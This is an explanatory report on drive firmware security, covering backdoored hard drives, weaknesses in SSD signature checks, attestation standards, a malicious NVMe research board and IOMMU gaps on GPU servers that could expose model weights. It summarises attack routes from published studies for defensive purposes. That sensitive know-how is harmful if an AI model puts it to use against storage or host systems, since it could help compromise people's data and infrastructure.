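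The researchers had more confidence in a check that began with the drive's permanent startup program, which always runs first, and verified each later piece of firmware as it loaded. Zaddach later added that this would not stop an attacker from injecting code into firmware that was already running. It would also be difficult to apply to drives that, like his, load extra pieces of firmware as needed.

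### Hobbyist work from 2013 to 2026

Jeroen Domburg, a hardware hacker known as Sprite_TM, independently modified another maker's drive in 2013. According to Hackaday's *Sprite_TM OHM2013 Talk Hacking Hard Drive Controller Chips* (2013), he started from a forum post that identified the drive's connections for JTAG, a standard interface for debugging chips. His work showed that a backdoor was feasible but did not include retrieving data remotely.

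In 2015, MalwareTech built a backdoor that changed data on its way from the drive to the host. Hackaday's *Hard Drive Rootkit Is Frighteningly Persistent* (2015) reported that the backdoor used these changes to start malicious code under Windows XP and could survive the owner's attempt to install clean firmware. Removing it required a special device to rewrite a memory chip on the drive.

In May 2026, Ryan Miceli, who writes the blog icode4.coffee, described how he had used the information now available to try to modify four drives on his own. For his Xbox 360 exploit, he wanted a drive that would pause briefly when the console read a particular block.

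| Drive | Source of the firmware | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Western Digital WD3200BEVT hard drive | Data-recovery forum | Ran altered code in the controller's memory |
| Samsung PM871a SSD | Update program on Lenovo's website | Unscrambled the firmware but reported no attempt to install a change |
| Samsung HM020GI hard drive | A contact with professional recovery equipment | Could not identify the type of processor code |
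| Hitachi HTS545032B9A300 hard drive | None found | Set aside |

On the Western Digital drive, Miceli connected a debugger through JTAG, which he had never used before. He traced read requests to a piece of firmware kept in the system area, then used vendor commands to alter the copy in the controller's memory. Reads that had taken almost no time now took about 450 milliseconds.

He never wrote the change to the platters, so it would have disappeared when the drive lost power. He had worried about ruining drives and had ordered separate memory chips, hoping to use them to recover from a bad update. Before he needed them, he discovered that the console exploit worked with an unmodified drive.

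Miceli ran his last test after a week of 20-hour days, whereas the 2013 project took ten person-months. But Zaddach and colleagues made a working backdoor and an update file to install it, while Miceli only added a delay that lasted until the power went off. His drive also had a working JTAG connection, which theirs lacked. The difference in time is therefore weak evidence of how much easier such work became between 2013 and 2026.

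Firmware is now often easy to get. Miceli found that makers' update programs can supply both the firmware and the method for unscrambling it, and the one he took apart covered more than two dozen Samsung SSD models. He also published his analysis scripts. Explanations of how the firmware works were harder to find. Most of those he found were in forum posts more than 15 years old, which were often wrong or applied to other models.

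AI may reduce this difficulty. Miceli did all the work in his post without it, but said he had since used it on other drives and had given Claude, Anthropic's AI model, access to debug one. He thinks keeping information about drive firmware obscure no longer hinders malware authors much. The post gives no results from the AI work, so it offers little support for that view.

### Which drives still accept altered code

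The clearest public demonstrations involve older hard drives. trulycrisp says that Western Digital still makes drives from a mid-2000s generation that the Equation Group's module could handle. Newly made ones may still reject altered firmware, because a manufacturer can add protections without replacing the whole design.

Modern drives generally encrypt their firmware and often require a valid signature, according to trulycrisp's overview of drive security. In a presentation for Seagate, Trantham (2017) listed signed firmware as a protection on the company's drives. Western Digital's *Protect Your Drive* says that the company's drives accept only firmware it has signed and check it each time they start, with each stage verifying the next. It also says that the company disables the debugging connections on its enterprise drives before they leave the factory, which would block the route Miceli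 used. These are the manufacturer's own descriptions, and Western Digital adds that some features may not be available on every product.

It is unclear whether the Samsung SSD would accept altered firmware. Miceli compared the files for the same firmware version in two physical formats of the drive and saw no sign of a strong signature, but he said this was not conclusive. His comparison cannot settle the question without an attempt to install such firmware.

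Some drives have a lock that blocks firmware updates until the host sends a particular command. MTU LUG's *Locked HGST drives* describes a Linux users' group's server drives with this lock. The group found a technician who, for about $10 a drive, would connect remotely, unlock the drives with an internal Western Digital tool and install official firmware made for another version of the same drives. His service shows that an outsider can get past the lock, but not whether the drives would accept altered code.

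## How SSD firmware is protected and where the protection has failed

An SSD needs more than a signature check on updates to protect it against altered firmware. An attacker who cannot forge a signature may still be able to change the firmware through a vendor command, connect a debugger to the circuit board, or install an old version with a known bug. Two detailed public studies, one of a cheap and very common controller and one of nine self-encrypting drives, found that a single gap could make the other protections useless.

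### How the protections fit together

To sign an update, the manufacturer calculates a hash of the firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs the hash with its private key. The drive holds the public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them, so copying everything in the drive should not help anyone sign altered firmware.

The drive makes this check when an update arrives, so it does not cover code written straight to the flash chips. Secure boot, which Zaddach and colleagues favoured, covers such code by checking the firmware stage by stage at every start. Gupta (2025) explains in *The evolving landscape of secure boot and device attestation* that secure boot depends on unchangeable code inside the controller. Nothing verifies this code, and the manufacturer cannot replace it once the chip has left the factory.

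Gupta, a firmware security engineer at the SSD maker Micron, also describes a block on downgrades. An old firmware version keeps its valid signature even after someone finds a serious bug in it, so an attacker could reinstall that version and exploit the bug. The controller prevents this by storing a minimum version number in fuses, tiny switches that the drive can set but never reset, and rejecting any older firmware.

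Manufacturers also have to lock the debug port and vendor commands, which engineers need but ordinary users do not. They can permanently disable the debug port by burning another fuse in the factory. Vendor commands usually stay available for repairs, but using them requires answering a challenge with the manufacturer's private key.

### The Phison S11 and its self-supplied key

The Phison S11 is a controller for budget SATA SSDs. Phison sells it, with a core firmware package, to other companies, which add their own brand and sometimes their own circuit board or choice of flash chips. trulycrisp lists 20 models that use it, including the Kingston A400, PNY CS900, Seagate BarraCuda Q1 and Toshiba TR200, and says the S11 is now more common than all of Phison's other SATA controllers combined.

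Kaspersky's point that an attacker must adapt an implant to each model applies less to S11 drives. They share a controller and core firmware, so much of the work should carry over from one model to another, though differences in the flash chips and each brand's changes to the firmware could still require some adjustment.

An S11 firmware file can carry a signature made with RSA, a standard and well-tested method, but the drive also installs unsigned files. If a file is signed, the drive checks the signature with a public key from the same file. An attacker can therefore generate a new key pair, sign the altered firmware with the private key and put the public key in the file. The check will succeed because it establishes only that the signature matches the key. In a sound design, the drive would already hold Phison's public key and ignore any key that came with the update.

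The drive does not store the signature with the installed firmware, so it cannot check the signature again. When the drive starts, the permanent code verifies only a checksum, a number calculated from the firmware by a fixed formula. This catches accidental damage, but anyone who alters the firmware can calculate a matching checksum.

A signature check on the main firmware at startup would not have been enough. The header in front of the firmware can contain short scripts that prepare the hardware, and the controller's permanent code runs them before it loads anything else. These scripts can write to any part of the controller's memory, so an attacker could use one to take control before the check began. An ordinary firmware update cannot fix this because the code that runs the scripts is permanent.

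Some S11 firmware versions require a correct response to a challenge before they accept sensitive vendor commands. However, the drive and the repair software share a secret and use an improvised cipher based on a checksum formula. The same cipher protects the firmware files, and each file includes the data needed to decrypt it. Most of the drives that trulycrisp tested had debug ports enabled in the fuses, but the ports did not work, probably because of the firmware.

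trulycrisp concludes that the S11 has no working protection against altered firmware, and has published code that reads and rewrites it. Malware with administrator rights on the host could install an altered version with the standard update command. The analysis does not include an implant, and its author would still have to change the firmware without breaking the drive.

### Nine drives with signature checks

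The drives in the second study had better protections. In *Self-encrypting deception*, Meijer and van Gastel examined nine SSDs from Crucial (a Micron brand), Samsung and SanDisk (owned by Western Digital at the time). The two Dutch researchers announced their first results in November 2018 and added the SanDisk drive in 2019. To find out whether a thief with a switched-off drive could read its data, they studied the firmware and usually took over the controller.

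All nine drives had some defence against unauthorised code, such as signature checks on updates, but the paper describes a way to take low-level control of eight of them.

| Drive | Route to control of the controller | Researchers' verdict on the encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Crucial MX100 | Open debug port | Compromised |
| Crucial MX200 | Open debug port | Compromised |
| Crucial MX300 | Rewriting a memory chip | Compromised |
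| SanDisk X600 | Rewriting a memory chip and exploiting a flaw in the permanent code | Probably compromised |
| Samsung 840 EVO | Open debug port | Depends on settings |
| Samsung 850 EVO | Open debug port | Depends on settings |
| Samsung 950 PRO | Open debug port | Probably safe |
| Samsung T3 portable | Open debug port | Compromised |
| Samsung T5 portable | Not attempted | Compromised |

An open debug port let the researchers stop the controller and change its memory. On the 850 EVO, they used the port to make the running firmware accept and install an update with an invalid signature. The altered code ran again after a power cycle, which implies that the drive did not check the signature at startup.

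Crucial had closed the debug port on the MX300 and started requiring a signature to unlock its vendor commands. Meijer and van Gastel found several programming errors in the firmware but could not use them to take control. Instead, they used a small memory chip on the circuit board that held the second stage of the startup code. The controller ran this code without verifying it, so rewriting the chip with an external device let them remove the signature check on updates and install their own firmware.

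The SanDisk X600 used the same Marvell controller, but SanDisk had turned on signature verification for the second stage. Meijer and van Gastel had already copied the permanent code from their MX300, and they found a flaw in it that let them bypass the verification on every controller of that type. They did not publish the details, which were still under embargo.

Samsung had closed the debug port on the T5 and offered no firmware files for download, which may have made the drive harder to alter. The researchers did not try to take control of it because they had shown by other means that its password did not protect the encryption key, and they decided that the attempt would be a lot of work for little extra evidence.

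Most of these methods require someone to open the computer and work on the drive itself. An attacker who could reach the host only over a network could realistically have compromised three of the nine models. On the MX100 and MX200, a vendor command unlocked by a fixed sequence of values could write any data to any part of the controller's memory. Meijer and van Gastel concluded that malware on the host could use this command to infect the firmware and survive a reinstalled operating system, though they did not report building such malware. The strong signature on Crucial's updates would not have prevented this, because the command bypassed the update process.

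SanDisk signed updates for the third model, the X600, with a symmetric method, in which the same secret key both creates and checks a signature. Every X600 therefore had to contain the key. The researchers found it among the drive's internal files, along with the key that encrypted the updates, and concluded that anyone who extracted both from a single drive could produce firmware that every X600 would accept. They thought SanDisk had chosen this method for speed and assumed that nobody would extract the keys.

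### Passwords that did not protect the key

When the owner of a self-encrypting drive sets a password, the drive should protect its encryption key so that even its own firmware cannot recover the key without the password.

On the MX100 and MX200, the firmware could read the key without the password. It only compared the password with a stored record and used the key if they matched. Meijer and van Gastel said in their slides that in the worst cases, "confidentiality relies on an if-statement". They changed the comparison in an MX100's memory, and the drive then accepted any password.

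The MX300 did connect the key to the password, but when the researchers set up BitLocker on it, the drive also saved several copies of an intermediate key under an empty password. That key unlocked everything else. The X600 kept a similar copy in most configurations.

The results for the Samsung internal drives depended on which of two locking standards the owner used. Meijer and van Gastel found no weakness in how the drives derived keys under the newer standard, TCG Opal, but under the older ATA standard, one of the two password modes left the key unprotected. They rated the 950 PRO "probably safe" mainly because few of its owners were likely to use the older standard.

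Because of the way flash works, the 840 EVO also sometimes saved its key records to a new location and left the old version in place. If the owner had just set a password for the first time, the old version could contain an unprotected key. This happened about once in every 20 changes, and about a week of office use overwrote the old record, so the researchers considered the attack mostly theoretical. A leftover key could also undermine the quickest way to erase a self-encrypting drive, which is to replace its key, making the encrypted data unreadable.

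Meijer and van Gastel blamed much of this on the complexity of Opal, which came without a reference design. The compliance tests checked a drive's responses to commands, so a drive that compared passwords and then used an unprotected key could pass.

These mistakes made a thief's work easier, but an implant would not need them, because it can read the data whenever the drive is unlocked.

### What the manufacturers fixed

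The three manufacturers together sold about 60 percent of SSDs between 2014 and 2018. The paper's abstract presents this share as the portion of the market affected by the problem, but the share includes models that the researchers never tested.

TechSpot's *Hardware-based disk encryption can be bypassed in certain SSDs* reports that Crucial released new firmware for all its affected drives. Samsung updated the T3 and T5 but told owners of its EVO drives to use software encryption. CERT Coordination Center's *Self-encrypting hard drives do not adequately protect data* (2018) records that Western Digital later issued an update for the X600. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed that update.

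The flaws also affected many Windows users who never chose drive encryption. By default, BitLocker used a drive's built-in encryption if the drive offered it, and turned off its own software encryption. After the disclosure, Microsoft changed this default in a preview version of Windows 10.

A firmware update can correct how a drive stores its keys, but it cannot rewrite the permanent code where Meijer and van Gastel found the Marvell flaw. A manufacturer may still be able to make such a flaw harder to exploit.

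### What is known about data-centre drives

These results do not show that current data-centre SSDs have the same faults. The S11 is a budget controller, and the nine drives were made for PCs or portable use, the newest released in 2017 or soon after. Large operators buy different models and can set their own security requirements. Much of the public information about those models comes from the companies that make them.

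In response to the 2018 study, Seagate told the CERT Coordination Center that all its Seagate Secure self-encrypting drives, including the enterprise models, had certified protections against the problems in the study, including those involving debug ports, vendor commands and unsigned code. It cited certificates under FIPS 140 and Common Criteria, two government-backed schemes in which independent laboratories test products. The certificates give the claim some support, but they cover particular products and tests, and Seagate did not cite any attempt by outsiders to break into the drives. CERT's notice listed Intel as unaffected without a statement from the company, and it gave the status of 14 of its 22 entries as unknown.

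Makers of newer drives claim further protections. Solidigm says a host can request firmware hashes from its D7-PS1010 and D7-PS1030 SSDs. In a press release, Virtium describes a small boot SSD for AI networking and data-centre computers as the first of its kind to pass a security appraisal called OCP S.A.F.E.

Data-centre operators and their suppliers agree on shared hardware designs through the Open Compute Project (OCP). Its *Datacenter NVMe® SSD Specification* sets out what several of the largest buyers want from manufacturers. Meta and Microsoft supported the first version in 2020, and version 2.5 (Stenfort, Prewitt and colleagues, 2023) also had authors from HPE, Dell and Google. Stenfort and Prewitt (2025), in *OCP Storage Project Update*, listed version 2.6 as the 2024 release and said version 2.7 was coming soon. A companion specification for SATA and SAS devices, which include hard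 drives, gained matching security rules in June 2025.

SANBlaze, which sells SSD testing equipment, describes how it tests the specification's secure-boot requirements. One test checks that a drive accepts firmware signed with a new key that the manufacturer has already set up. Once the drive is running that firmware, the test tries to install an update signed with the old key, which the drive must reject without changing anything. If manufacturers couldn't revoke old keys this way, a stolen signing key would keep working on every drive already sold.

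This kind of test would catch a drive that installs unsigned firmware, as the S11 does. It would probably miss a hidden command like the one on the MX100 or an unverified memory chip like the one on the MX300, because the tester would have to know where to look. Meijer and van Gastel found both by reading the firmware and examining the board.

For several years, the Open Compute Project (OCP) has asked for more than signed updates. In *Setting the Security Standard*, Lagar Cavilla (2022) relayed its message to the storage industry: "Make SSD security boring and consistent". The request included attestation through a common protocol and compliance with US government guidance on protecting firmware and recovering from attacks on it. The general requirements in OCP's *Secure Boot* also cover cancelling old keys, transferring a device to a new owner, and recovery.

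A broader set of OCP rules, called S.O.L.I.D., applies to SSDs and hard drives as well as servers and network equipment. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, it requires devices to block firmware downgrades and use signatures that should resist future quantum computers. It also requires attestation, with trusted hardware or startup code computing the hashes.

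Not all drives in service will meet the latest rules. In a talk for Seagate, *Challenges and Opportunities in Storage Security*, VanderHoeven (2024) pointed out that storage devices stay in use for years, so manufacturers have to plan for threats more than ten years ahead. VanderHoeven also complained that the industry had too many competing requirements. An operator cannot infer a drive's protections from the newest specification and has to check which version that model meets and who tested it.

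### Five ways in

Which protections matter depends on how an attacker reaches the drive. The Equation Group's module ran on the host, while the NSA's catalogue also listed intercepting a computer on its way to the buyer.

| Route of entry | Main protections | How it could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator rights on the host | Signed updates, locked vendor commands, a block on downgrades | The drive trusts a key in the update (S11) or has a command that writes to its memory (MX100) |
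| Interception in transit | Secure boot, closed debug ports, attestation on arrival | The attacker rewrites startup code that the controller does not verify (MX300) |
| Insider or coerced manufacturer | Independent review of the firmware | The malicious version has a genuine signature |
| Stolen signing key | Cancelling the old key, checking hashes against a list of official releases | The attacker acts before anyone notices the theft, or finds the key in a drive (X600) |
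| Firmware bug | Prompt updates and a block on downgrades | The attacker changes code in memory after the startup checks |

A host administrator can attack many drives at once, which makes signed updates and locked commands especially important in a large cluster. Intercepting a drive is slower, but it gives the attacker time with the circuit board. Meijer and van Gastel noted that such an attacker could also disturb the power supply at the exact moment of a signature check and make the drive accept a bad signature. They knew of no SSD on the market with the defences needed to stop this, although they did not try the attack.

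### When the manufacturer is the source

A signature identifies who approved a piece of firmware but doesn't show what the code does. If an employee adds an implant before the manufacturer signs the release, or a government forces the company to add one, the signature will be genuine and every drive will install the firmware. Secure boot will then protect the implant by stopping anyone else from replacing it with unsigned code.

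Nothing published about the Equation Group establishes that a manufacturer helped in this way. But the possibility limits how much a buyer can rely on signing, because the buyer has to trust everyone who can change the code or use the key.

If the manufacturer sent altered firmware to one customer, its hash would differ from that of the public release, and customers who compared hashes might notice. This comparison would not reveal an implant in the public release, because the hash would be the same everywhere. Finding that implant would require someone outside the company to examine the source code and confirm that the firmware on the drives was built from it.

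### How far to trust a drive's report about itself

Attestation could reveal a drive whose firmware is not on the operator's list of approved firmware. The usual protocol is SPDM, from the standards body DMTF. The host sends the drive a random number, and the drive replies with hashes of its firmware and a signature covering the hashes and the number. The random number prevents the drive from reusing an old answer. Each drive has its own signing key, which the manufacturer certifies. SPDM has included these functions since its first version, and *Updates On SPDM Specifications* (Hilland and Henning, 2025) lists a newer extension that carries SPDM messages over NVMe, SAS and SATA.

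Open Compute Project's *OCP Security Announces Version 1.0 Specs for Root of Trust* describes a trusted component in the server that checks its devices before the operator treats the server as secure. This should expose a drive that someone swapped in transit, because the substitute would lack the original's key. It should also expose firmware signed with a key stolen from the manufacturer, if the host compares the firmware hashes with a list of official releases. A host that checked only for a valid manufacturer's signature would accept that firmware.

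A drive's answer is harder to trust if the drive already contains an implant. If the main firmware calculates the hashes and can use the signing key, an implant can report the genuine version's hash and sign it. The certificate will be valid because the answer does come from that drive.

A better design has the permanent startup code hash the next piece of firmware before running it. The controller then stores the hash where later code cannot change it and prevents that code from accessing the signing key. An implant in the main firmware would change the hash and could not hide the change. Lagar Cavilla's request for measurement inside the SSD and the S.O.L.I.D. rules both point to this kind of design.

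The older drives show how attestation could fail. An attacker who exploited a flaw like the one in Marvell's permanent code could take control before the drive measures its firmware and falsify the result. The MX300 kept a unique secret for protecting stored data in write-once memory, but code running on the controller could still use it. If a newer drive guarded its attestation key no better, an implant could use the key to sign false reports.

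Even an accurate measurement has the limitation Zaddach noted for startup checks. If an attacker later changes the code in memory, the drive will still report the correct hash. Restarting the drive would remove the change, but an attacker with malware still on the host could exploit the same bug again.

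## A malicious NVMe drive built from a cheap circuit board

Manufacturers use signed firmware and attestation to keep hidden code out of drives. In a paper published on 1 November 2024, Wertenbroek and Dassatti studied what a host is exposed to once hidden code is already in the drive. They built a malicious drive, which they called eNVMe, by writing NVMe firmware for a circuit board costing less than $200 rather than breaking into a commercial SSD.

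The host accepts the board as an ordinary NVMe SSD because it identifies itself as one over PCIe and responds correctly to a standard set of commands. Windows and Linux include a driver that works with any such device, so the owner does not have to install anything.

The eNVMe firmware is open source and based on Linux, which made the attacks much easier to write. Zaddach and colleagues first had to learn how somebody else's firmware worked, whereas a researcher using the eNVMe board can write an attack as a normal program, with existing hacking tools and Linux's file system support. The firmware also runs on other boards with a suitable PCIe connection and is offered to other researchers as a test platform.

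### Dormant code and a file that changes once

In one demonstration, the malicious code does nothing until the host writes data containing a certain pattern. The 2013 hard-drive backdoor had a similar trigger.

A dormant program is hard to find by testing. A buyer could run a new drive for weeks, compare everything written with everything read back, and see a normal SSD. The attacker doesn't need an account on the host, only a way to get data saved there, such as a file upload, an email or a log entry. But the activation pattern must reach the drive intact, so compression or encryption on the host would normally prevent it from working.

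In another demonstration, the device returned an altered version of a file the first time the host read it and the genuine version afterwards. If the file is a program that runs at startup, one altered read may be enough, because the host then has the malicious version in memory.

This attack leaves less evidence than the 2013 backdoor because the stored file stays genuine, whereas the backdoor wrote its false data to the platters. An investigator who copies the drive on another computer may find nothing wrong, as long as the device does not alter the file there too. The best chance of catching the change is on the original host while it is still running, because the operating system may keep the altered file in its cache, which a restart would erase.

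The read-back check that Zaddach and colleagues proposed would not help much either, because a drive that alters only reads can pass it by returning the genuine data until the host next boots.

### Controlling the host through its memory

On hosts with no active IOMMU, Wertenbroek and Dassatti used DMA to take control of a Linux computer in 42 seconds and a Windows computer in 11.

DMA attacks generally work by searching memory for a recognisable piece of the operating system and changing it, for example so that a password check always succeeds. The change disappears when the computer restarts, but the drive can make it again. Disk encryption does not stop the attack, because the host has already unlocked the disk.

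The two times come from particular computers and methods, so they do not show that Windows is four times easier to attack than Linux. A server with a terabyte or more of memory might take longer to search, but the delay would matter little because a drive may stay in a server for years.

### Searching images on the drive

The device also used its own processor to run an image search on the files stored on it. An attacker who could send only a little data out of a building could use such a search to choose a few valuable files instead of copying the whole drive.

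The search takes time and power. A drive could search slowly while the host is idle, but it would then draw more power than an idle drive should. An operator who records each drive's power use might notice, although SSDs also do legitimate background work, such as clearing old flash blocks. A commercial controller probably has much less spare processing capacity than a board that runs Linux, so this result is the hardest to transfer to a real SSD.

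The demonstrations depend on different weaknesses in the host:

| Demonstration | Needs an inactive IOMMU | Needs unencrypted data |
|---|---|---|
| Waking dormant code with a pattern in written data | No | Yes |
| Altering a program on its first read | No | Yes, on the system disk |
| Taking control of the host by DMA | Yes | No |
| Searching stored images | No | Yes |

An owner who turns on only one protection is therefore still vulnerable to some of the attacks. A malicious drive can also undo protections if the host reads their settings from unprotected files on that drive.

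### How far the results apply to commercial drives

Windows and Linux treated the eNVMe device as a normal drive, and they would treat a commercial SSD with an implant the same way. The device is therefore good evidence of how exposed a host would be to an implant with the same abilities.

The circuit-board drive is much weaker evidence about what an implant in a commercial SSD could do. Wertenbroek and Dassatti did not have to get past signed firmware, fit their code into a few spare megabytes or keep a fast translation layer working. The DMA attack also assumes that the firmware can choose any memory address. Commercial NVMe controllers contain DMA circuitry too, but an attacker would have to find out how to direct it, and the method could differ between controllers.

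An attacker could install the board itself in a target's computer. Anyone who looked inside the case would probably notice it, because it is a small general-purpose computer and not a retail SSD. A manufacturer or a well-funded intelligence agency could package similar hardware to look like a retail SSD.

The hosts were desktop-class machines, whereas an AI cluster uses servers with different memory, startup settings and PCIe layouts. The tests also started with the malicious device already connected. They don't show how often attackers have done this or how many drives in use would allow it.

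Later researchers have still taken the threat seriously. A US Naval Academy survey by Srinivasan in *Security and Forensics* lists device impersonation and DMA attacks over NVMe among the active threats from SSDs. *CertiFlash* (2026) groups eNVMe with D-Shield, a design that moves encryption and integrity checks to the host's processor so that the host does not have to trust the SSD's firmware. *CertiFlash* helps a manufacturer prove that its own translation layer cannot break certain security rules. The proof covers the code the manufacturer examined, so a buyer would still need to know that the drive is running that code.

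### Three minimum defences

Wertenbroek and Dassatti recommend, at a minimum, an active IOMMU, secure boot on the host, and encryption outside the drive, each of which covers a gap in the others.

The drive has power and can use DMA before the operating system loads, so the computer's startup firmware needs to turn on the IOMMU's DMA protection and hand it over to the operating system without a gap.

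Even then, the drive can read and change the memory it shares with the host. The IOMMU divides memory into pages, usually of 4 KB, so the drive may also have access to unrelated data on a shared page. The shared memory includes the queues through which the host sends requests and receives results. Sommer, Misono and colleagues (2026), in *CVM-Store*, warn that a malicious controller could corrupt these queues, or drop and reorder requests. Some fast storage software does not check for this, so the researchers added checks to the driver in their own system.

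Secure boot on the host works like the drive's secure boot, but it protects the computer's startup software. If the drive returned an altered startup program, it would fail the signature check. This matters even on an encrypted computer, because the program that asks for the disk password usually sits on an unencrypted part of the drive. Without secure boot, the drive could supply a version that records the password.

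Secure boot usually verifies the core of the operating system and its drivers, but not every program that runs later, such as the one that handles logins. Encrypting data before it reaches the drive covers much of this gap, because the drive cannot recognise that program or replace it with a working malicious version. The IOMMU must also keep the drive from reading the encryption key in the host's memory.

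The authors also discuss open-source firmware and open hardware for SSDs, which would let outsiders look for hidden functions.

### Why a self-encrypting drive does not help

A self-encrypting drive would not stop any of the eNVMe attacks, because its controller handles the unencrypted data. An implant could search for images, watch for a pattern or change a program just as it could on a drive without encryption.

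Brož, Čierniková and colleagues (2026) write in *Linux disk encryption and self-encrypting drives* that users must trust the manufacturer and the firmware, which could leak the encryption key, look for keywords in the data, or save logs in a hidden area for someone to collect later. Their study looked for ordinary mistakes, not such sabotage, in 38 consumer SSDs that support TCG Opal, the standard that Meijer and van Gastel had examined.

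The researchers tested each drive without examining its internals. They wrote a known pattern, told the drive to change its encryption key, and read the same area again. The drive decrypted the old data with the new key, which should have produced noise, so visible patterns would indicate a fault in the encryption. The researchers found problems on some drives, including possible reuse of a value that should be unique to each sector and poor randomness in a random-number function. They also excluded 12 other drives that turned out to support only password locking, a type they had repeatedly seen on sale as hardware-encrypted.

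These results add to the case against relying on the drive alone, but they concern desktop and laptop models.

Brož and colleagues also added support for Opal drives to LUKS, the standard Linux disk-encryption system. LUKS can now combine the drive's encryption with its own, so if one layer fails, the other still protects a stolen drive. Only the LUKS layer, which runs on the host, helps against an implant in the drive.

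### What host-side encryption hides

Host-side encryption prevents an implant from reading files or model checkpoints and from finding them by searching for known content. It also defeats the written trigger, because an attacker who uploads a file cannot predict its encrypted form.

The drive still has access to each request's block numbers, size and arrival time. A server that saves a checkpoint every hour may produce hourly bursts of large writes, which an implant could identify as likely checkpoints without decrypting anything. It could also detect which parts of the disk the host reads at startup.

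The standard disk encryption method, AES-XTS, reveals a little more. It usually combines the key with the sector number, so the same data written twice to the same sector produces the same encrypted result. Chrapek, Orenbach and colleagues (2025) note in *Hazel* that an observer can therefore tell when two versions are equal. An implant that kept old copies could detect which parts of a file had changed between saves.

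An attacker might use these visible patterns to send a signal. Srinivasan describes covert timing channels in which a program varies how often it deletes data or forces the SSD to erase blocks, and a receiver reads the message from the resulting delays. An implant would be well placed to receive such a message because it has access to every request. But the attacker would have to control the timing of storage requests on the host, which is harder than posting a comment on a website.

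The drive also stores LUKS's encryption settings in plain text, along with an encrypted copy of the key that protects the data. The owner's password unlocks that copy. An implant could save this record, and anyone who had it and the old password could recover the key. Changing the password would not help, because the same key would still decrypt the data. An operator who suspects that a password has leaked would therefore need to re-encrypt the data with a new key. A long random key held outside the drive avoids the risk of a guessable password.

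Encryption that hides data does not necessarily detect changes to it, which is a separate problem for stored models.

### What encryption on the host costs

Wertenbroek and Dassatti put a drive's remaining performance at 50 to 80 percent, based on reports from 2018 to 2023, one of which is an anonymous Reddit post. Newer measurements on server hardware are more reliable.

Sommer and colleagues tested a Kioxia CM7-R, a fast data-centre NVMe drive, in a server with AMD processors. They measured how quickly an ordinary virtual machine could read from it using the encryption built into Linux:

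| Protection | Read speed | Share of unencrypted speed | Processor use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.41 GB/s | 100% | 26% |
| AES-XTS | 10.33 GB/s | 77% | 38% |
| AEGIS-128, which also detects changes | 8.14 GB/s | 61% | 46% |
| AES-XTS with a separate check for changes | 5.94 GB/s | 44% | 74% |

Standard encryption therefore reduced the read speed by 23 percent, near the favourable end of the older range. The loss was larger in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts to keep the cloud provider from reading it. There, AES-XTS reduced the speed from 6.56 to 4.10 GB/s, which is 63 percent of the unencrypted speed.

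A slower drive may lose no speed. Chrapek and colleagues found that AES-XTS could match the raw speed of the one SSD they tested, although it used about 30 percent of the processor. Brož and colleagues say that software encryption can keep up with any SATA drive, at roughly 500 MB/s, but becomes a significant bottleneck on fast NVMe models. The percentage of speed lost depends heavily on the drive, so the range quoted in 2024 is not a general rule.

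Much of the remaining slowdown comes from how the software handles the data. In Sommer and colleagues' system, the processor encrypts one piece of data while the drive transfers another. For large files, using a single processor core and checking for altered or outdated data, write speed stayed within about 1 percent of the raw drive's and read speed within 1 to 19 percent. When the researchers ran encryption and transfer one after the other, the same test took 70 to 76 percent longer.

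They also saved and loaded a 105 GB checkpoint of Llama 3 8B, a fairly small language model. Their encrypted file system saved it at about 6.5 GB/s, or about 16 seconds for the whole checkpoint, as fast as the standard Linux file system ext4 on the same machine. It loaded the checkpoint at 11.5 GB/s, within 2.3 percent of ext4. This suggests that encryption doesn't have to slow checkpointing down, though the test used only one server and one drive, and a large training run writes much bigger checkpoints from many servers at once.

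Chrapek and colleagues moved the work off the main processor and onto an NVIDIA BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors and encryption hardware. In a storage test that imitated training on NVIDIA H100 GPUs, their system reduced speed by 1 to 2 percent. The operator then has to trust the network card, which also runs firmware.

Both systems are research prototypes. An operator using standard Linux tools on the fastest drives should still expect noticeably slower reads and higher processor use. These drawbacks hardly seem prohibitive for an organisation protecting a valuable model.

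### IOMMU settings on GPU servers

The IOMMU is harder to use well in an AI cluster than on a desktop computer. GPUs, the processors that train most large models, work fastest when other devices can send data straight to them. One version of NVIDIA's technology for this, GPUDirect, lets a network card exchange data with GPU memory, and another, GPUDirect Storage, does the same for storage. NVIDIA says the direct path increases bandwidth, shortens delays and reduces the load on the host's processor.

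Isolation works best when all traffic between devices goes up to the main processor, where the IOMMU can check it. NVIDIA's *GPU troubleshooting* warns that on servers without virtual machines, this detour can significantly reduce performance, and the guide's source text adds that it can make the system hang.

In an archived installation guide for GPUDirect Storage from the time of CUDA 11.4, NVIDIA told users of servers outside its own DGX line to disable the IOMMU, because this had worked best for both function and speed. A server set up this way would have had no IOMMU protection against the kind of DMA attack that the eNVMe device carried out.

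AMD's *Input-Output Memory Management Unit (IOMMU)* says that Linux enables the IOMMU by default, but that an administrator can disable it or choose "passthrough" mode. This seems to conflict with the 2024 finding that Fedora left the IOMMU off. The processor may explain the difference, since Linux has not always handled Intel's and AMD's IOMMUs the same way.

In passthrough mode, the IOMMU is on and can isolate devices assigned to virtual machines, but devices that the host itself uses get direct access to physical memory. A malicious drive in that group could reach the host's memory much as if the IOMMU were off, so an operator has to check which mode applies to each drive, not only whether the IOMMU is on.

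PCIe switches, which connect several devices to one processor, also have a feature called Access Control Services (ACS) that can force traffic between two devices to go through the processor. If the administrator relaxes this setting, the switch can pass traffic directly from one device to the other without going through the IOMMU. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Testing*, which covers servers with its recent GB300 hardware, says that GPUDirect needs specific ACS settings to open these direct routes. AMD's *Troubleshooting common GPU cluster networking issues* tells administrators of MI300X clusters to make sure the switch firmware allows direct transfers.

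AMD's design reduces the conflict somewhat because its Instinct GPUs exchange data with each other over separate links rather than PCIe. AMD notes that network cards still use direct PCIe transfers to reach the GPUs.

The layout of a server can put an SSD right beside these routes. In an H200 example in NVIDIA's *System Setup and Installation*, each GPU shares a switch with a network card and one or two storage devices. The guide recommends this grouping because it gives the best GPUDirect performance. If the switch allows direct traffic from the SSD, a malicious drive might be able to reach GPU memory, including the weights of a model in use. Host-side disk encryption would not protect weights that the GPU is already using. The eNVMe tests did not cover such a server, so this remains a plausible attack that depends on the GPU, the switch and their settings.

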